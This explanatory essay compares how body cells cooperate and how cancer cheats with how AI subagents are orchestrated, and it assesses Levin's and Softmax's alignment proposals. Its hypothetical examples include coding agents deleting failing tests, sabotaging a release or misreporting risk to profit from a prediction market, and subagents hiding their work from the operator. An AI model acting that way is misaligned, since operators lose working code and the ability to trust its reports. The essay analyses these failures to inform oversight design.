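# Applying lessons from cellular cooperation to AI subagents and multi-agent systems

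## How the cells of a body cooperate, and what AI subagents are

Nearly all of the tens of trillions of cells in a human body work for the body as a whole. Their ancestors were single cells that grew and divided for themselves, as bacteria still do. Occasionally a cell in the body starts to do the same, which is how cancer begins. AI companies face a problem that looks similar. They run language models in groups, where one program gives parts of a task to many others, called subagents, and all of them need to work toward the overall task. Several researchers have proposed adapting the body's safeguards to these systems.

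### Cells, genomes and cancer

A cell is the smallest unit of life that can feed itself and divide in two. Almost every cell contains a genome, a complete set of the organism's DNA, which holds the instructions for making proteins. A person starts as one fertilised egg, and each cell division copies the genome, so an adult's cells all carry nearly the same DNA. This is an important reason they cooperate. Small differences arise because copying sometimes goes wrong and because radiation and some chemicals damage DNA. A change that arises this way in a body cell is called a somatic mutation. The cell passes it to all its descendants, but the person's children don't inherit it.

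Children inherit only from the germ line, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm. All the other cells make up the soma, and their lineages end when the body dies. *Volvox*, a green alga that lives in colonies of many thousands of cells, has a very simple version of this split. Its large germ cells reproduce, while its small somatic cells beat their flagella to move the colony. *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) describes mutants in which the small cells do their job for a while, then grow large and turn into germ cells.

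Cells with the same genome can differ because each type uses only part of it. Differentiation turns a cell into a specialised type, such as a neuron or a muscle fibre. Many specialised cells never divide again, and the body replaces lost cells from stem cells, which stay unspecialised. Damage inside a cell or signals from other cells can trigger apoptosis, the cell's orderly self-destruction.

Cancer develops when mutations disable enough of these controls in one line of cells. The cells grow into an abnormal mass called a tumour, which counts as cancer once its cells break through the membrane that bounds their tissue or settle elsewhere in the body.

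### Five kinds of cooperation and five ways to cheat

Suppose a mutation makes one cell in the gut divide a little faster than its neighbours. It leaves more descendants than they do, some of those descendants mutate further, and the fastest of them spread in turn. Natural selection therefore operates inside the body, on a scale of years, and it can favour the very cells that will kill the body. Biologists who study cooperation call this cheating. The word sounds like an accusation, but Aktipis and colleagues use it in a narrow sense: a cell cheats if it breaks shared rules, including rules that its genes encode, and gains an advantage in fitness by doing so. No plan or intention comes into it. (The biologist Michael Levin explains cancer differently, as a shrinking of the goals that a cell pursues.)

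Their paper sorts the rules into five "foundations" of multicellular cooperation and pairs each with a form of cheating. Two of the five govern the number of cells. One is a limit on proliferation. Apart from stem cells, their immediate descendants and a few tissues that regenerate well, such as the liver, cells hardly divide. Redundant checks control cell division, and a cell that starts to divide when it shouldn't can kill itself or permanently stop dividing. The lead author, Athena Aktipis, adds in Scientific American's *How Evolution Helps Us Understand Cancer and Control It* that a cell normally needs growth signals from its neighbours before it can replicate. The corresponding form of cheating is uncontrolled proliferation, in which cancer cells escape all these controls.

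Controlled cell death is the second check on cell numbers, and a cell cheats by surviving when it should die. This process shapes organs in the embryo and removes infected, malformed or surplus cells in the adult. The gene TP53 is central to it. Signs of trouble, such as a build-up of mutations or abnormal proteins, activate the gene's protein, which can halt division and start DNA repair. If repair is not enough, the protein starts apoptosis, a form of controlled cell death.

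Division of labour is another foundation of cellular cooperation, and it depends on differentiation, the process by which cells become specialised. Cancer cells cheat by losing their specialised form or never acquiring it, so they take up room in an organ without doing its work. The paper calls this deregulated differentiation. Pathologists grade a tumour's severity by how much differentiation remains.

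Resource allocation matters because oxygen and nutrients cannot reach the inside of a large body by diffusion alone, so animals distribute them through blood vessels. A tumour can send out signals that make new vessels grow to supply it, which is called resource monopolisation. Finally, cells have to look after the environment they share by clearing away waste and dead cells and maintaining the extracellular matrix, a mesh of proteins that holds tissue together. Cancer cells release enzymes that digest the matrix. This environmental degradation also helps the tumour invade nearby tissue.

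Aktipis and colleagues collected reports of tumours and tumour-like growths from across the tree of life, including the seven lineages in which complex bodies evolved independently, to see how general the pattern is. Wherever they found such growths, including in mushrooms, seaweeds and corals, there were too many cells and some had lost their proper form. Reports of growths monopolising resources or degrading their surroundings came only from animals and plants, perhaps because few people have looked for this elsewhere.

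A good deal of this evidence is inferred from appearance. The authors count a disorganised lump on a seaweed as cheating on the division of labour, and they acknowledge that they often could not tell whether a mass came from cells dividing too much or dying too little. So the five foundations are better treated as a checklist than as five separately measured mechanisms.

The controls hold up fairly well. The paper cites a set of more than 9,000 necropsies in which cancer turned up in 2.8% of mammals, 2.2% of reptiles and 1.9% of birds, which is low for bodies with so many cells that could become cancerous. The lifetime figures for people are a good deal higher. But once cells have stopped cooperating with the body, they may start cooperating with each other by sharing growth factors and helping one another hide from the immune system. In Scientific American, Aktipis cites a study in which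 clumps of tumour cells in the blood were 23 to 50 times more likely than single cells to seed a new tumour.

### Models, agents and subagents

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. A company can run thousands of copies of one model at once, all with the same weights. The copies differ in their context, which is the instructions, messages and memory available to each one as it runs. Two copies with different contexts can behave very differently, much as a neuron and a liver cell do despite sharing a genome, though the comparison may have limits.

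An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. The result of each step enters its context, and it chooses the next step based on that result. A subagent is an agent started by another agent or an ordinary program to do part of a larger task. The orchestrator is the agent or program that divides the task, starts the subagents and combines their results.

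Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, is a convenient example because its workings are public. Each subagent has its own context, instructions, tools and permissions. By default, a subagent runs on the same model, with the same weights, as the conversation that started it, but its context normally includes none of that conversation's history.

Suppose a programmer asks such a system to let customers of a small web shop reset their passwords by email. The orchestrator first starts a subagent that is allowed to read files but not change them. This subagent reads thirty files and reports in one paragraph that the shop already has code for sending emails, and where it stores the passwords. The thirty files stay in the subagent's context. A major reason for using a subagent is to keep such clutter out of the orchestrator's context. The orchestrator then writes a short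 plan and gives it to a second subagent, which has permission to edit files and writes the feature. A third subagent tests the feature and finds that reset links never expire, so the orchestrator asks the second to fix that.

A fourth subagent reviews the finished code without having seen how it was written. According to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, this helps because the reviewer does not inherit the assumptions and blind spots of the main conversation. The orchestrator reads the review and reports to the programmer, who is the operator here, meaning the person whose goals the system is meant to serve.

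The four subagents did different jobs. In an ensemble, several agents instead answer the same question independently, and a program combines their answers, for instance by a vote. Real systems mix the two. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes a research procedure in which agents search the web from several angles, check one another's sources and vote on each claim. The orchestrator is a script that fixes in advance what runs next. Such scripts can run dozens to hundreds of agents, many more than an agent can run by handing out a few tasks each turn.

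Groups of agents have become large. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that 16 agents sharing one codebase wrote a 100,000-line compiler for $20,000. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a group of agents, with on the order of 10,000 running at the same time, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down.

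OpenAI's researchers split their agents into groups whose members could message one another. They assigned some groups to prove that solutions to the equations always stay smooth, and others to prove that they can break down. When a group of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, the researchers moved agents from other tasks to Navier–Stokes. They also used Codex, the company's programming agent, to gather the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The agents produced the proof about 88 hours after the start, having sent 2.7 million messages and written some 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. That is an average of 270 messages and 13 million tokens per agent across 10,000 agents. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

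### Candidate counterparts

Agent systems already have something resembling each of the five foundations. Claude Code limits how many subagents can run at once. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes one setting that stops a subagent after a fixed number of turns and another that gives it a separate copy of the code. Shared files also need upkeep. When Anthropic had a team of agents write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the system kept a plain-language description of each theorem statement so that agents could search for and reuse earlier results.

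These features mostly exist to contain costs and confusion, though. Anthropic says it caps the number of agents in a scripted run to limit the cost of a runaway script. A script that starts too many agents by mistake gains nothing from it, so it isn't cheating in the biologists' sense. The same goes for two subagents that edit one file at the same time, which Anthropic calls "a recipe for conflict", since both may be trying to do what the operator asked. Another difference is that a cell carries much of the machinery for its own restraint and destruction, whereas a subagent is controlled by the software around it, which counts its turns and refuses its requests.

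So the table lists resemblances, and every pairing in it is a candidate still to be tested.

| Foundation in the body | Cheating in cancer | Candidate counterpart, still to be tested | Example in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on proliferation | Uncontrolled proliferation | Spawning limits | By default Anthropic allows 20 subagents at once and three layers of nesting, with no cap on the total over a session |
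| Controlled cell death | Inappropriate survival | Termination | Anthropic offers a maximum number of turns; in scripted runs, an agent that stalls restarts at most five times and then fails |
| Division of labour | Deregulated differentiation | Roles | Each subagent has its own instructions and tools, so that an explorer, for example, cannot edit files |
| Resource allocation | Resource monopolisation | Compute budget | Anthropic shows a warning when a scripted run passes 25 agents or a projected 1.5 million tokens, but the warning does not stop the run |
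| Care of the shared environment | Environmental degradation | Rules for shared files | A subagent can work on an isolated copy of the code |

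## What has been proposed, and by whom

Claude Code's spawning limits and turn counters restrain subagents from outside. Two groups of researchers also want to borrow from the body whatever makes a cell work for the whole. One group is Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, with Léo Pio-Lopez, also at Tufts, and Benjamin Lyons, an independent researcher. The other is Softmax, a small research lab in San Francisco that Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, started with Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin. The groups are in contact, and Shear commented on a draft of the Levin group's paper. But they disagree on the basic question of whether agents need to share goals to be aligned, meaning that they reliably act as people intend.

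### Cells with larger goals

In *From Cancer to AI Alignment*, Lyons, Pio-Lopez and Levin (2026) start by defining an agent broadly, as any system that monitors some variable and acts to keep it near a preferred value, so a thermostat qualifies. Agents differ in the size of the goals they pursue. Levin uses the term "cognitive light cone" for the extent, in space, time or any other relevant dimension, of the largest goal a system can actively pursue. This is different from how far the system can see or reach. For example, a person can see and feel a tumour without being able to do anything about it.

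A single cell's cone is tiny, covering things like local acidity and the cell's own hunger, but a group of cells can have a far larger one. When an axolotl, a kind of salamander, loses part of a limb, the cells at the stump rebuild exactly what is missing and then stop, wherever the cut was. The group behaves as if its goal were a complete limb, though no single cell has a goal that large. This suggests that a light cone can be measured by disturbing something and watching whether the system restores it. In the web-shop example, a tester could break a file that the password feature needs but that lies outside one subagent's assigned job, then see whether the subagent repairs it, reports it or carries on. The paper doesn't describe such a test for AI systems, and without one, any claim about the size of their cones is a matter of opinion.

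The authors call the signals that bind parts into a whole "cognitive glue". Among the body's signals, they emphasize bioelectricity most: the voltages across cell membranes, which neighbouring cells share through channels called gap junctions. They say the pattern of voltages across a tissue stores a target shape. Experimenters can produce a two-headed flatworm by changing that pattern, without editing the worm's genes.

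Lyons and colleagues propose that a self-interested cell responds to such signals because cells share stress. Stress means the distance between a system and its goal, and a cell under stress changes what it is doing until the stress falls. If the stress spreads to its neighbours, they change what they are doing too. The shared stress signals a problem and gives them a reason to act on it at the same time. This works because the signal doesn't identify its source, so the receiving cell can't tell its neighbour's stress from its own.

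They argue that prices work in a similar way. When someone finds their bread mouldy and buys another loaf, the price rises slightly and other shoppers buy a bit less. These shoppers don't feel the first buyer's hunger and notice only that bread has become more expensive.

It is less obvious what would do this job among AI agents. A message from one subagent to another arrives as text, often with the sender's name on it. The receiver can read, for example, that the login tests are failing and go on with its own work. If its developers trained the receiver to treat every such report as its own problem, anyone who could insert a false report could steer it.

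In this picture, cancer occurs when the glue fails. A cancer-promoting gene or prolonged stress closes a cell's connections, the cell loses access to the tissue-wide pattern, and its goals shrink back to feeding, moving and dividing. In this view, the cell is no more selfish than any other, but its self has become smaller, so the rest of the body is now part of its surroundings.

### Misalignment as an externality

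Lyons and colleagues connect cells to AI through economics. They propose to treat misalignment between people and AI systems as an externality, which is a cost that one party imposes on another who has not agreed to it. They think standard economics can't define an externality, however. Suppose Alice's loud parties are worth $10 to her and cost her neighbour Bob $20 in lost sleep. If both are rational, Bob pays her perhaps $15 to stop, and each ends up $5 better off. If the parties are worth $20 to Alice and cost Bob only $10, he puts up with them, and an economist counts the noise as part of what he has chosen. Either way, Bob has made a choice, so nobody has imposed anything on him, but the same reasoning implies that he also chooses things he can't affect, such as the orbit of Mars.

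Their repair limits what an agent can be said to choose. They redefine an externality as an event that matters to an agent's goals but lies outside its cognitive light cone. For example, carbon monoxide is an externality for someone without a detector. A storm is not an externality for someone who can insure against it, even though nobody can stop it.

The argument conflates two breakdowns. In the account of cancer, the tumour cell's cone shrinks, whereas in the definition of an externality, the victim's cone falls short. The two may usually occur together in a body, but among AI agents one can occur without the other. A subagent that knows only its own small task may do damage that the orchestrator notices and reverses at once. Another may understand the whole project very well and hide what it is doing. Wider goals would help with the first subagent. With the second, the operator needs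 to see more, and giving the subagent more information could make it harder to catch.

### Whether values have to match

Lyons and colleagues argue that alignment depends on whether each agent's effects register with the other agents and with the system as a whole, and has nothing to do with how well the agents' values match. They conclude that alignment is mainly an engineering problem, and that asking whether one agent is aligned in isolation is meaningless.

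This view has some merit. A baker and a customer only need to agree on the price of a loaf. Anthropic also reported in 2026 that multi-agent systems found less ethical but more effective solutions than a single agent did, and warned that agents given alignment training individually can still misbehave as a group.

But good values in each agent may still be necessary, even if that finding suggests they are insufficient. Suppose Alice knows exactly how badly Bob is sleeping and enjoys the thought. She has every relevant fact, and the parties continue. One could reply that sharing stress means more than sharing facts, because Bob's distress has to become Alice's own. But then the signal has changed what motivates her, which most people would call a change in her values.

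An experiment could settle much of the question of whether agents' behavior depends only on their connection to each other. Two groups of agents would get the same task and the same message channels, but one agent in the second group would also get a private instruction that conflicts with the operator's aim. If only connection matters, that instruction should make little difference, and behavior should get worse only when someone cuts the channels. That result would be surprising, because language models generally follow instructions, and a good message channel seems as likely to help an agent undermine the task as to stop it.

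The comparison with markets also assumes that buyers can't simply take goods without paying. An agent with enough access to seize computing time has no need to bid for it. The paper counts laws and norms among the things that govern people, but its proposal for AI relies on prices.

### From national income to an alignment compiler

The proposed "alignment compiler" is named after Levin's "anatomical compiler", an imagined technology that would translate a desired body shape into the signals that lead cells to build it. An alignment compiler would translate desired conduct into signals that lead AI systems and people to adopt it, and a market would supply those signals. Lyons and colleagues explain the idea using a scheme that the economist Scott Sumner proposed for central banks.

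Suppose a central bank wants national income, before adjustment for inflation, to grow by 5% a year. It could offer a futures contract that pays the buyer $100 for every percentage point by which growth exceeds 5%, and costs the buyer $100 for every point by which growth falls short. Traders who expect 7% growth will buy, since they expect to make $200 per contract. In the automated version of the scheme, the bank responds to each purchase by acting to lower expected growth, and to each short sale by acting to raise it. Trading settles down when traders expect 5% growth, because neither buying nor short selling then offers a profit. The bank hits its target by using what the traders know, so it doesn't have to build a detailed model of the economy, which is expensive and unreliable.

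Similarly, people would use an alignment compiler to ask AI systems what people would have to do to get the behavior they want from the systems. The authors expect markets to draw out genuine beliefs where a direct question might get a made-up or strategic answer. They also suggest that each trade could automatically trigger a compensating step, as in the central bank's case. They don't say what the contract would be, who would decide the outcome, or what an AI system would do with its winnings.

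In one version that could be tested, an operator with several hundred coding agents offers a contract that pays $1 if an outside audit finds a serious security flaw in the next release. A price of 8 cents means the traders put the chance at roughly 8%. If the operator will tolerate only 2%, its software assigns another reviewer whenever purchases push the price above 2 cents. After a few dozen releases, the operator can compare the prices with what the auditors found and with the answers the agents gave when asked directly.

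The central bank's scheme works partly because no ordinary trader can move national income. A coding agent can put a flaw in the code. Suppose honest work leaves a probability *q* of a flaw and sabotage raises it to *s*. An agent that holds *n* contracts, and expects sabotage to cost it *c* dollars in penalties, comes out ahead by sabotaging the release whenever

*n* × (*s* − *q*) > *c*.

With *q* at 2%, *s* at 90% and 1,000 contracts, sabotage adds $880 to the expected payout. If the expected penalty is $100, the operator has to cap holdings at 113 contracts per agent, but the cap fails if an agent can trade through other copies of itself. Agents on the other side of the bet profit if the auditors find nothing, so they gain by hiding flaws.

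The agent may also not care about the payoff. A simpler payment than a market price makes the problem easy to see. Let an agent report a probability *r* that there is a flaw, and after the audit pay it 1 − (*r* − *x*)², where *x* is 1 if the auditors found a flaw and 0 if they didn't. An agent that wants only the payment does best by reporting its true belief, *b*. Now let it give the payment a weight *w*, and let it also gain *k* for each unit by which its report goes up, because the report affects something else it wants. Its best report becomes

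*r* = *b* + *k* / (2*w*).

An agent that believes the risk is 30% but wants to look safe (*k* = −0.4) reports 10% at a weight of 1 and zero at half that weight. As the weight shrinks further, even a slight interest in the report's effect outweighs the payment.

Markets are better protected against false information than single reports because other traders can profit by correcting a false price. But those traders must know the price is wrong and want the payoff, and a market made up of copies of one model may have no such traders. The operator could train agents to want the payoff, but that would also give them a motive for sabotage. It would instil a value, which the paper's first claim says alignment can do without, so the two claims are in tension.

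Even an honest answer could be unwelcome. Once Bob has paid Alice to stop her parties, she has a reason to threaten parties she never meant to throw. An AI system that gains concessions by saying what it wants in return for good behaviour has much the same incentive.

### Softmax's organic alignment

Softmax's *Align to flourish* starts from nearly the opposite premise, that alignment always comes down to shared fundamental goals. The company uses the term "organic alignment" for when members of an interdependent group adopt the group's healthy development as their own goal. On this view, a liver cell and a muscle cell do very different things, but both work for the organism's flourishing. The company contrasts this with hierarchical alignment, in which an AI system obeys a person or a set of rules. It objects that hierarchy works only until the person or the rules are wrong, which becomes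 more likely as the subordinate becomes more capable.

Softmax trains agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward, in simple game-like worlds where the other players are learning too. This is hard because a strategy that works now may fail as the other players change. Under Softmax's plan, small groups of agents would first learn to align with each other. Each successful group would then act as one larger agent and train with other such groups. This would repeat at larger scales until the agents could align with people.

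Agarwal (2026), in *Red Button, Blue Button*, explains why the company thinks current training falls short. The title refers to a poll in which everyone chooses a button. People who press red survive regardless, and people who press blue survive only if more than half choose blue. Language models often lean towards blue when they answer quickly and towards red when they reason at length, although Agarwal cautions that small changes in wording shift the answers. Agarwal argues that training on mathematics and code teaches models to hold everyone else's choice fixed and optimise their own, and proposes adding training that rewards reasoning well about other reasoners and sustaining cooperation when there are incentives to break it. The essay contains no results from such training. Agarwal also concedes that multicellular life has produced "disastrous cancers", and that agents in a many-agent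 world might get better at defecting and hiding their motives.

Softmax's *CoGames* describes a planned suite of games for measuring how well agents align and collaborate with other agents and with people. Cogs vs Clips, an early simulation, was the only game in the suite. Each team received a collective score, which rewards coordination but can't test whether an agent would cooperate when it could gain by cheating, since no player could do well by harming its team. Softmax has since replaced the *cogames* package with Coworld, a platform where people enter their own coding agents in competitive leagues.

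Softmax's *Ledger*, a game on that platform, gets closer to the problem. Eight language-model agents play repeated dilemmas in pairs, and each meets every other agent twice over 14 rounds. Each agent keeps one public name throughout an episode, and the game records all its moves. An agent can therefore benefit from a reputation for cooperating, so it is unclear whether it cooperates for the group's sake or for its own standing. Hiding the names, or telling the agents which round is the last, would help distinguish these motives.

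In November 2026, Softmax's list of publications, *Writing*, contained essays and statements of aims, and no title mentioned an experimental result. The whole plan depends on a group that has learned to cooperate being able to act as one agent at the next level up. The league tables show which entries win, but not whether a group can do this.

Shear compares failures of the organic approach to cancer and failures of the hierarchical approach to coups. He accepts that the organic approach requires every agent to realign itself constantly and that any step can go wrong, but he expects agents that share the right goals to become more robustly aligned as they get smarter. He also considers endless growth itself cancerous, so by his standard an AI system that tried to take over everything would already have failed.

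One critic replied online that this stability depends on attackers not having too great an advantage over defenders. Shear answered that cells need both a tendency to stay aligned and an immune system for when that fails. This is sensible, but it relies on policing for much of what shared goals were meant to achieve. The same critic doubted that agents would adopt cooperative values deeply, since cooperating out of self-interest would look identical from outside. Evolution's use of organic alignment doesn't prove much either, because evolution can't design anything from the top down. The critic added that methods of supervising AI with the help of other AI might also improve as models get smarter, in which case hierarchy isn't the trap that Softmax describes.

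Shear's contrast implies that groups of peers should fail often and in small ways at first, while groups under an orchestrator should fail rarely but all at once, when something corrupts the orchestrator. The small failures among peers can still grow into serious ones, as cancer does from a single cell.

### Agents that predict one another

Both groups also expect agents to get along better if they can predict each other. The formal version of this idea is active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent keeps an internal model that predicts what it will sense, and reduces its prediction errors by revising the model or acting on the world. Lyons and colleagues argue that parts that share signals come to share a model, so each can anticipate the others and their errors in predicting one another fall. Softmax is less explicit about the theory, but its *research that inspires us*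 list includes work behind the related idea that one can model cells, organisms and tribes as having beliefs. Agarwal wants agents that treat themselves as part of the environment they are modelling.

Two subagents working on one codebase won't overwrite each other's work if each can predict which files the other will edit. But predicting each other's actions doesn't give them the same goal, just as two chess players can share an excellent model of the game and use it to try to beat each other.

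A defender of active inference could reply that a preference, in this theory, is a kind of prediction, since an agent expects to observe the states it prefers and acts to bring them about. Agents that shared a complete model would therefore share preferences too. This reply saves the idea by bringing shared goals back in. Lyons and colleagues also end by saying that alignment arises from giving people and AI systems a common goal. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their claim that values don't matter. Perhaps they mean that the goal belongs to the whole and the parts needn't be aware of it, just as an axolotl's cells have no concept of a limb. But that wouldn't describe an agent that can read its instructions and work out whom they benefit.

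### Two theories of cancer, two remedies

What to do about a stray agent depends on which theory of cancer one borrows. In Levin's theory, the tumour cell has lost contact with its tissue, which suggests reconnecting it. This loss may not require a mutation. Lyons and colleagues say that physical barriers that interrupt gap-junction contact can promote tumours without any earlier genetic change. In the selection theory, which underlies Aktipis and colleagues' idea of cellular cheating, mutant cells outbreed their neighbours, so the theory suggests removing them.

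Both theories can be true of the same tumour. A mutation might close a cell's gap junctions, and if the isolated cell then divides faster, selection will spread the mutation. The theories differ on the effect of restoring the connection. If lost contact is the underlying cause, the cells should behave normally again even though they still carry their mutations. If selection is, the benefit should tend to wear off, because cells that stop responding to the signal will outgrow those that still respond.

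Much of the evidence for reconnection comes from experiments on the laboratory frog *Xenopus*. Levin's group altered the voltage across the animals' cell membranes, in one study by using light-controlled proteins that move charged particles through the membrane. Lyons and colleagues report that such interventions prevented or reversed tumour development, and that other bioelectric treatments reduced tumour growth. They don't say how many animals developed tumours with and without treatment, or how long the effect lasted. The duration would distinguish the two theories. As they present it, the evidence supports the claim that reconnection can work, but it doesn't show that cancer is usually disconnection.

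Tumours also do things that don't look like the result of lost contact, such as recruiting blood vessels and spreading in clumps. Lyons and colleagues acknowledge that cancer cells communicate and cooperate. Tumour cells seem to keep the channels that benefit them and lose the ones that restrain them, which is what selection would produce.

A subagent might start deleting failing tests instead of fixing the code because nobody told it that the customer wrote those tests and needs them. The remedy is then to reconnect it by restoring the missing instruction and giving it access to the other subagents' findings. But it might also have had the instruction and deleted the tests anyway, because training had rewarded it for getting rid of failures by any means. More information won't help in that case, and the operator should stop it, discard its changes and keep its notes out of the shared memory.

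The operator can test whether missing information was the cause by giving a fresh copy the same task with the missing instruction in its context. If the copy leaves the tests alone, missing information was probably the cause. If it deletes them too, removing the first subagent won't achieve much. A surgeon can cut out a tumour because the rest of the body doesn't carry its mutations, but every copy of the subagent has the weights that produced the behaviour.

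Stopping an honest subagent wastes some of its work, but reconnecting one that is working against the operator gives it more information and more access to the other subagents. Since a subagent is easy to restart, it seems better to stop it first and investigate afterwards. Medicine has more reason to try reconnection, because a patient can't be restarted and the treatments that kill tumour cells are often toxic to healthy ones.

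## Checking whether agents share what cells share

Copies of one model share all their weights, much as the cells of a body share nearly all their genes. If shared genes make cells cooperate, shared weights might make agents cooperate too. Judging whether they would requires knowing how shared genes lead to cooperation.

### Hamilton's rule

A cell that stops dividing for the good of the body leaves no descendants, so one might expect any gene behind this behaviour to die out. In 1964, the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed why it can spread. The cell's relatives may carry the same gene, and if its sacrifice helps them enough, the next generation contains more copies of the gene than before. Natural selection favours the sacrifice when

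*r* × *B* > *C*.

*C* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, and *B* is the number of extra offspring the recipient has as a result. *r* is their relatedness, or how much more likely they are to share a gene than two random members of the population. It is 1 for clones, ½ for full siblings and 0 for strangers. A helper that gives up 10 offspring must therefore bring a clone more than 10 extra offspring or a full sibling more than 20, and no benefit to a stranger is large enough.

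Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022) explain in *Multicellularity in animals* that relatedness counts only at the place in the genome that controls the behaviour. A new mutation exists in no other cell of the body, so its *r* is 0 however closely the rest of the genome matches, and near-perfect clones can still come into conflict. In *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, Bourke (2023) describes cancer in these terms, explaining that the mutations that drive a tumour's growth are unrelated to the genes at the same positions in the body's eggs or sperm.

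Amoebae of the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* live separately until conditions turn harsh, then gather into a fruiting body in which some become a sterile stalk and others become spores. Howe and colleagues give the average relatedness in wild groups as 0.98. At that level, the rule favours joining the stalk if the benefit to the others exceeds the loss to the amoeba by a little over 2%. Yet the small genetic differences within groups are enough that traits can still spread by getting a strain more than its share of the spores.

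### Starting again from one cell

Most animals we know well start as a single cell, a stage called a bottleneck. Suppose 1% of the cells in a population are cheaters. A colony that grows from one random cell has a 99% chance of being free of them. A colony that grows from 100 random cells is free of them only if all 100 are cooperators, and the chance of that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Cheaters make up 1% of the founding cells in both cases. If a single cell founds each colony, a cheater's colony contains only cheaters, so they have no cooperators to exploit. But if 100 cells do, a typical cheater starts alongside about 99 cooperators.

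Suppose a cheater in a mixed colony leaves twice as many spores as each of its neighbours, and a colony made up entirely of cheaters produces a third as many spores as a healthy one. If cheaters start at 1% of the population, their share falls to about 0.3% after one generation when each colony grows from a single cell, but rises to nearly 2% when each grows from 100 cells. By Hamilton's rule, cooperation is also harder to sustain with more founders. Two random cells from a colony with *N* equal, unrelated founders share a founder with probability 1/*N*, so their average relatedness is 1/*N*. With 100 founders, helping a random member of the colony is favoured only if it adds more than 100 times as much to the recipient's reproduction as it takes from the helper's.

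Bottlenecks may not have evolved to suppress cheaters. Nedelcu and May point out in *Group maintenance in clonal multicellularity* that sexual reproduction has to pass through a single cell anyway. They also cite an experiment in which a single-celled alga evolved a multicellular life cycle with a bottleneck before any conflict among its cells had arisen. Suppressing cheaters could have been a useful side effect. Subagents get fresh contexts to reduce clutter, and this may have the same side effect.

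### How well the theory holds up

*Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity* (Fisher, Cornwallis and West, 2013) compared 168 species. In 149 of them, groups form when daughter cells stay with their parent, which makes the group clonal. In the other 19, groups form when separate cells come together. Nine of the 12 clonal lineages had become obligately multicellular, meaning that they can no longer complete their life cycle as single cells. None of the five other lineages had. If the way groups form made no difference, all nine would be clonal by chance about 1% of the time.

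Clonal species also had about six times as many cell types and were about twice as likely to have sterile cells. They had larger groups and a higher proportion of sterile cells, but these differences weren't statistically significant. The sample included only five non-clonal lineages, and the researchers inferred relatedness from life cycles instead of measuring it.

Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016), in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, tested the cause more directly in the fungus *Neurospora crassa*. Its threads can fuse with those of its neighbours, and their nuclei, which hold the genes, then mix. The researchers compared an ordinary strain with a mutant that can't fuse, keeping eight lines of each and moving spores to fresh medium 31 times. Every spore started as a single cell, so both strains had a bottleneck at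 each transfer. But the spores lay so close together that the ordinary colonies soon merged into one, while the mutants stayed separate.

Spore yield fell in all eight fusing lines, to about a third of the original on average, but didn't change significantly in the lines that couldn't fuse. Every fusing line had produced cheaters. One type made about 1/64 as many spores as its ancestor when it grew alone, but most cheaters increased their share when mixed with nine times as many ancestral spores. Three of the evolved types lost this advantage when paired with a strain they couldn't fuse with.

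Grum-Grzhimaylo, Bastiaans and colleagues (2021), in *Somatic deficiency causes reproductive parasitism in a fungus*, later explained how the cheaters gain their advantage. The cheaters can't start a fusion, but normal threads still fuse with them. They therefore contribute little to the feeding network, while their nuclei take up extra room in the threads that make spores. This benefits them only while they are fairly rare.

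All the fusing lines came from one strain, so their nuclei were nearly identical at the start. A common origin and regular bottlenecks weren't enough to protect them, because individuals could merge afterwards. This matters for agents with a shared memory.

Many animals, however, do well with fewer safeguards than the theory suggests they need. *Hydra*, a small freshwater animal, usually reproduces by budding off a many-celled copy of itself. Howe and colleagues describe laboratory strains of a flatworm that have reproduced only by splitting for decades and seem to function as well as sexual strains. Sponges and many other animals also lack a separate germ line, so the same stem cells can produce both body tissue and eggs or sperm throughout life.

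Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin (2024), in *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity*, compared 129 lineages and found that organisms with a strict bottleneck in every generation had no more cells or cell types than the rest. Those that set their germ line aside early did have more cell types, but the link disappeared when the researchers left out animals. They suggest that an occasional bottleneck may be enough. They may have misclassified some species, because they counted a bottleneck as strict whenever nobody had reported budding or splitting. Still, complex bodies seem to need a clonal origin much more than they need a bottleneck in every generation.

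### Same weights, different goals

A neuron and a liver cell do different jobs but have the same interests in Hamilton's sense, because the genes of both can reach the next generation only through the same eggs or sperm. Subagents have no such common interest. Helping a copy doesn't normally produce more copies, so it is unclear what *B* and *C* would count. A subagent's goals come from its training and, to a large extent, its context. If an operator tells one copy to sell a car for as much as possible and another to buy it for as little as possible, they will bargain against each other even though their weights are identical.

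The point about single genes applies well to agents. The important match is in whatever sets their goals, and much of that is in the context. Two copies with identical weights can therefore still have different goals, much as a tumour cell behaves differently from its neighbour despite sharing nearly all its genes.

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether models cooperate more when told that they are playing themselves. In each of 20 rounds, a player received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pot. The pot grew by 60%, and the players split it equally. With two players, for each point put in, the giver loses 0.2 points and the other player gains 0.8. A player that valued the other's points at more than a quarter of its own should therefore put in everything. With four players, the threshold is a half. Copies that treated one another as clones would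 value one another's points as much as their own, so they would put in everything in either game.

In the first two experiments, the researchers paired different models and falsely told each that it was playing against itself. Whether this made a model give more or less depended on its instructions. In the first experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 gave an average of 3.3 points more per round when told it faced itself if both players had been instructed to be selfish, but 0.4 points less if both had been instructed to prioritise collective welfare. The gain under selfish instructions shrank to 0.5 points after the researchers reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the opponent's name each round and stopped asking for reasoning.

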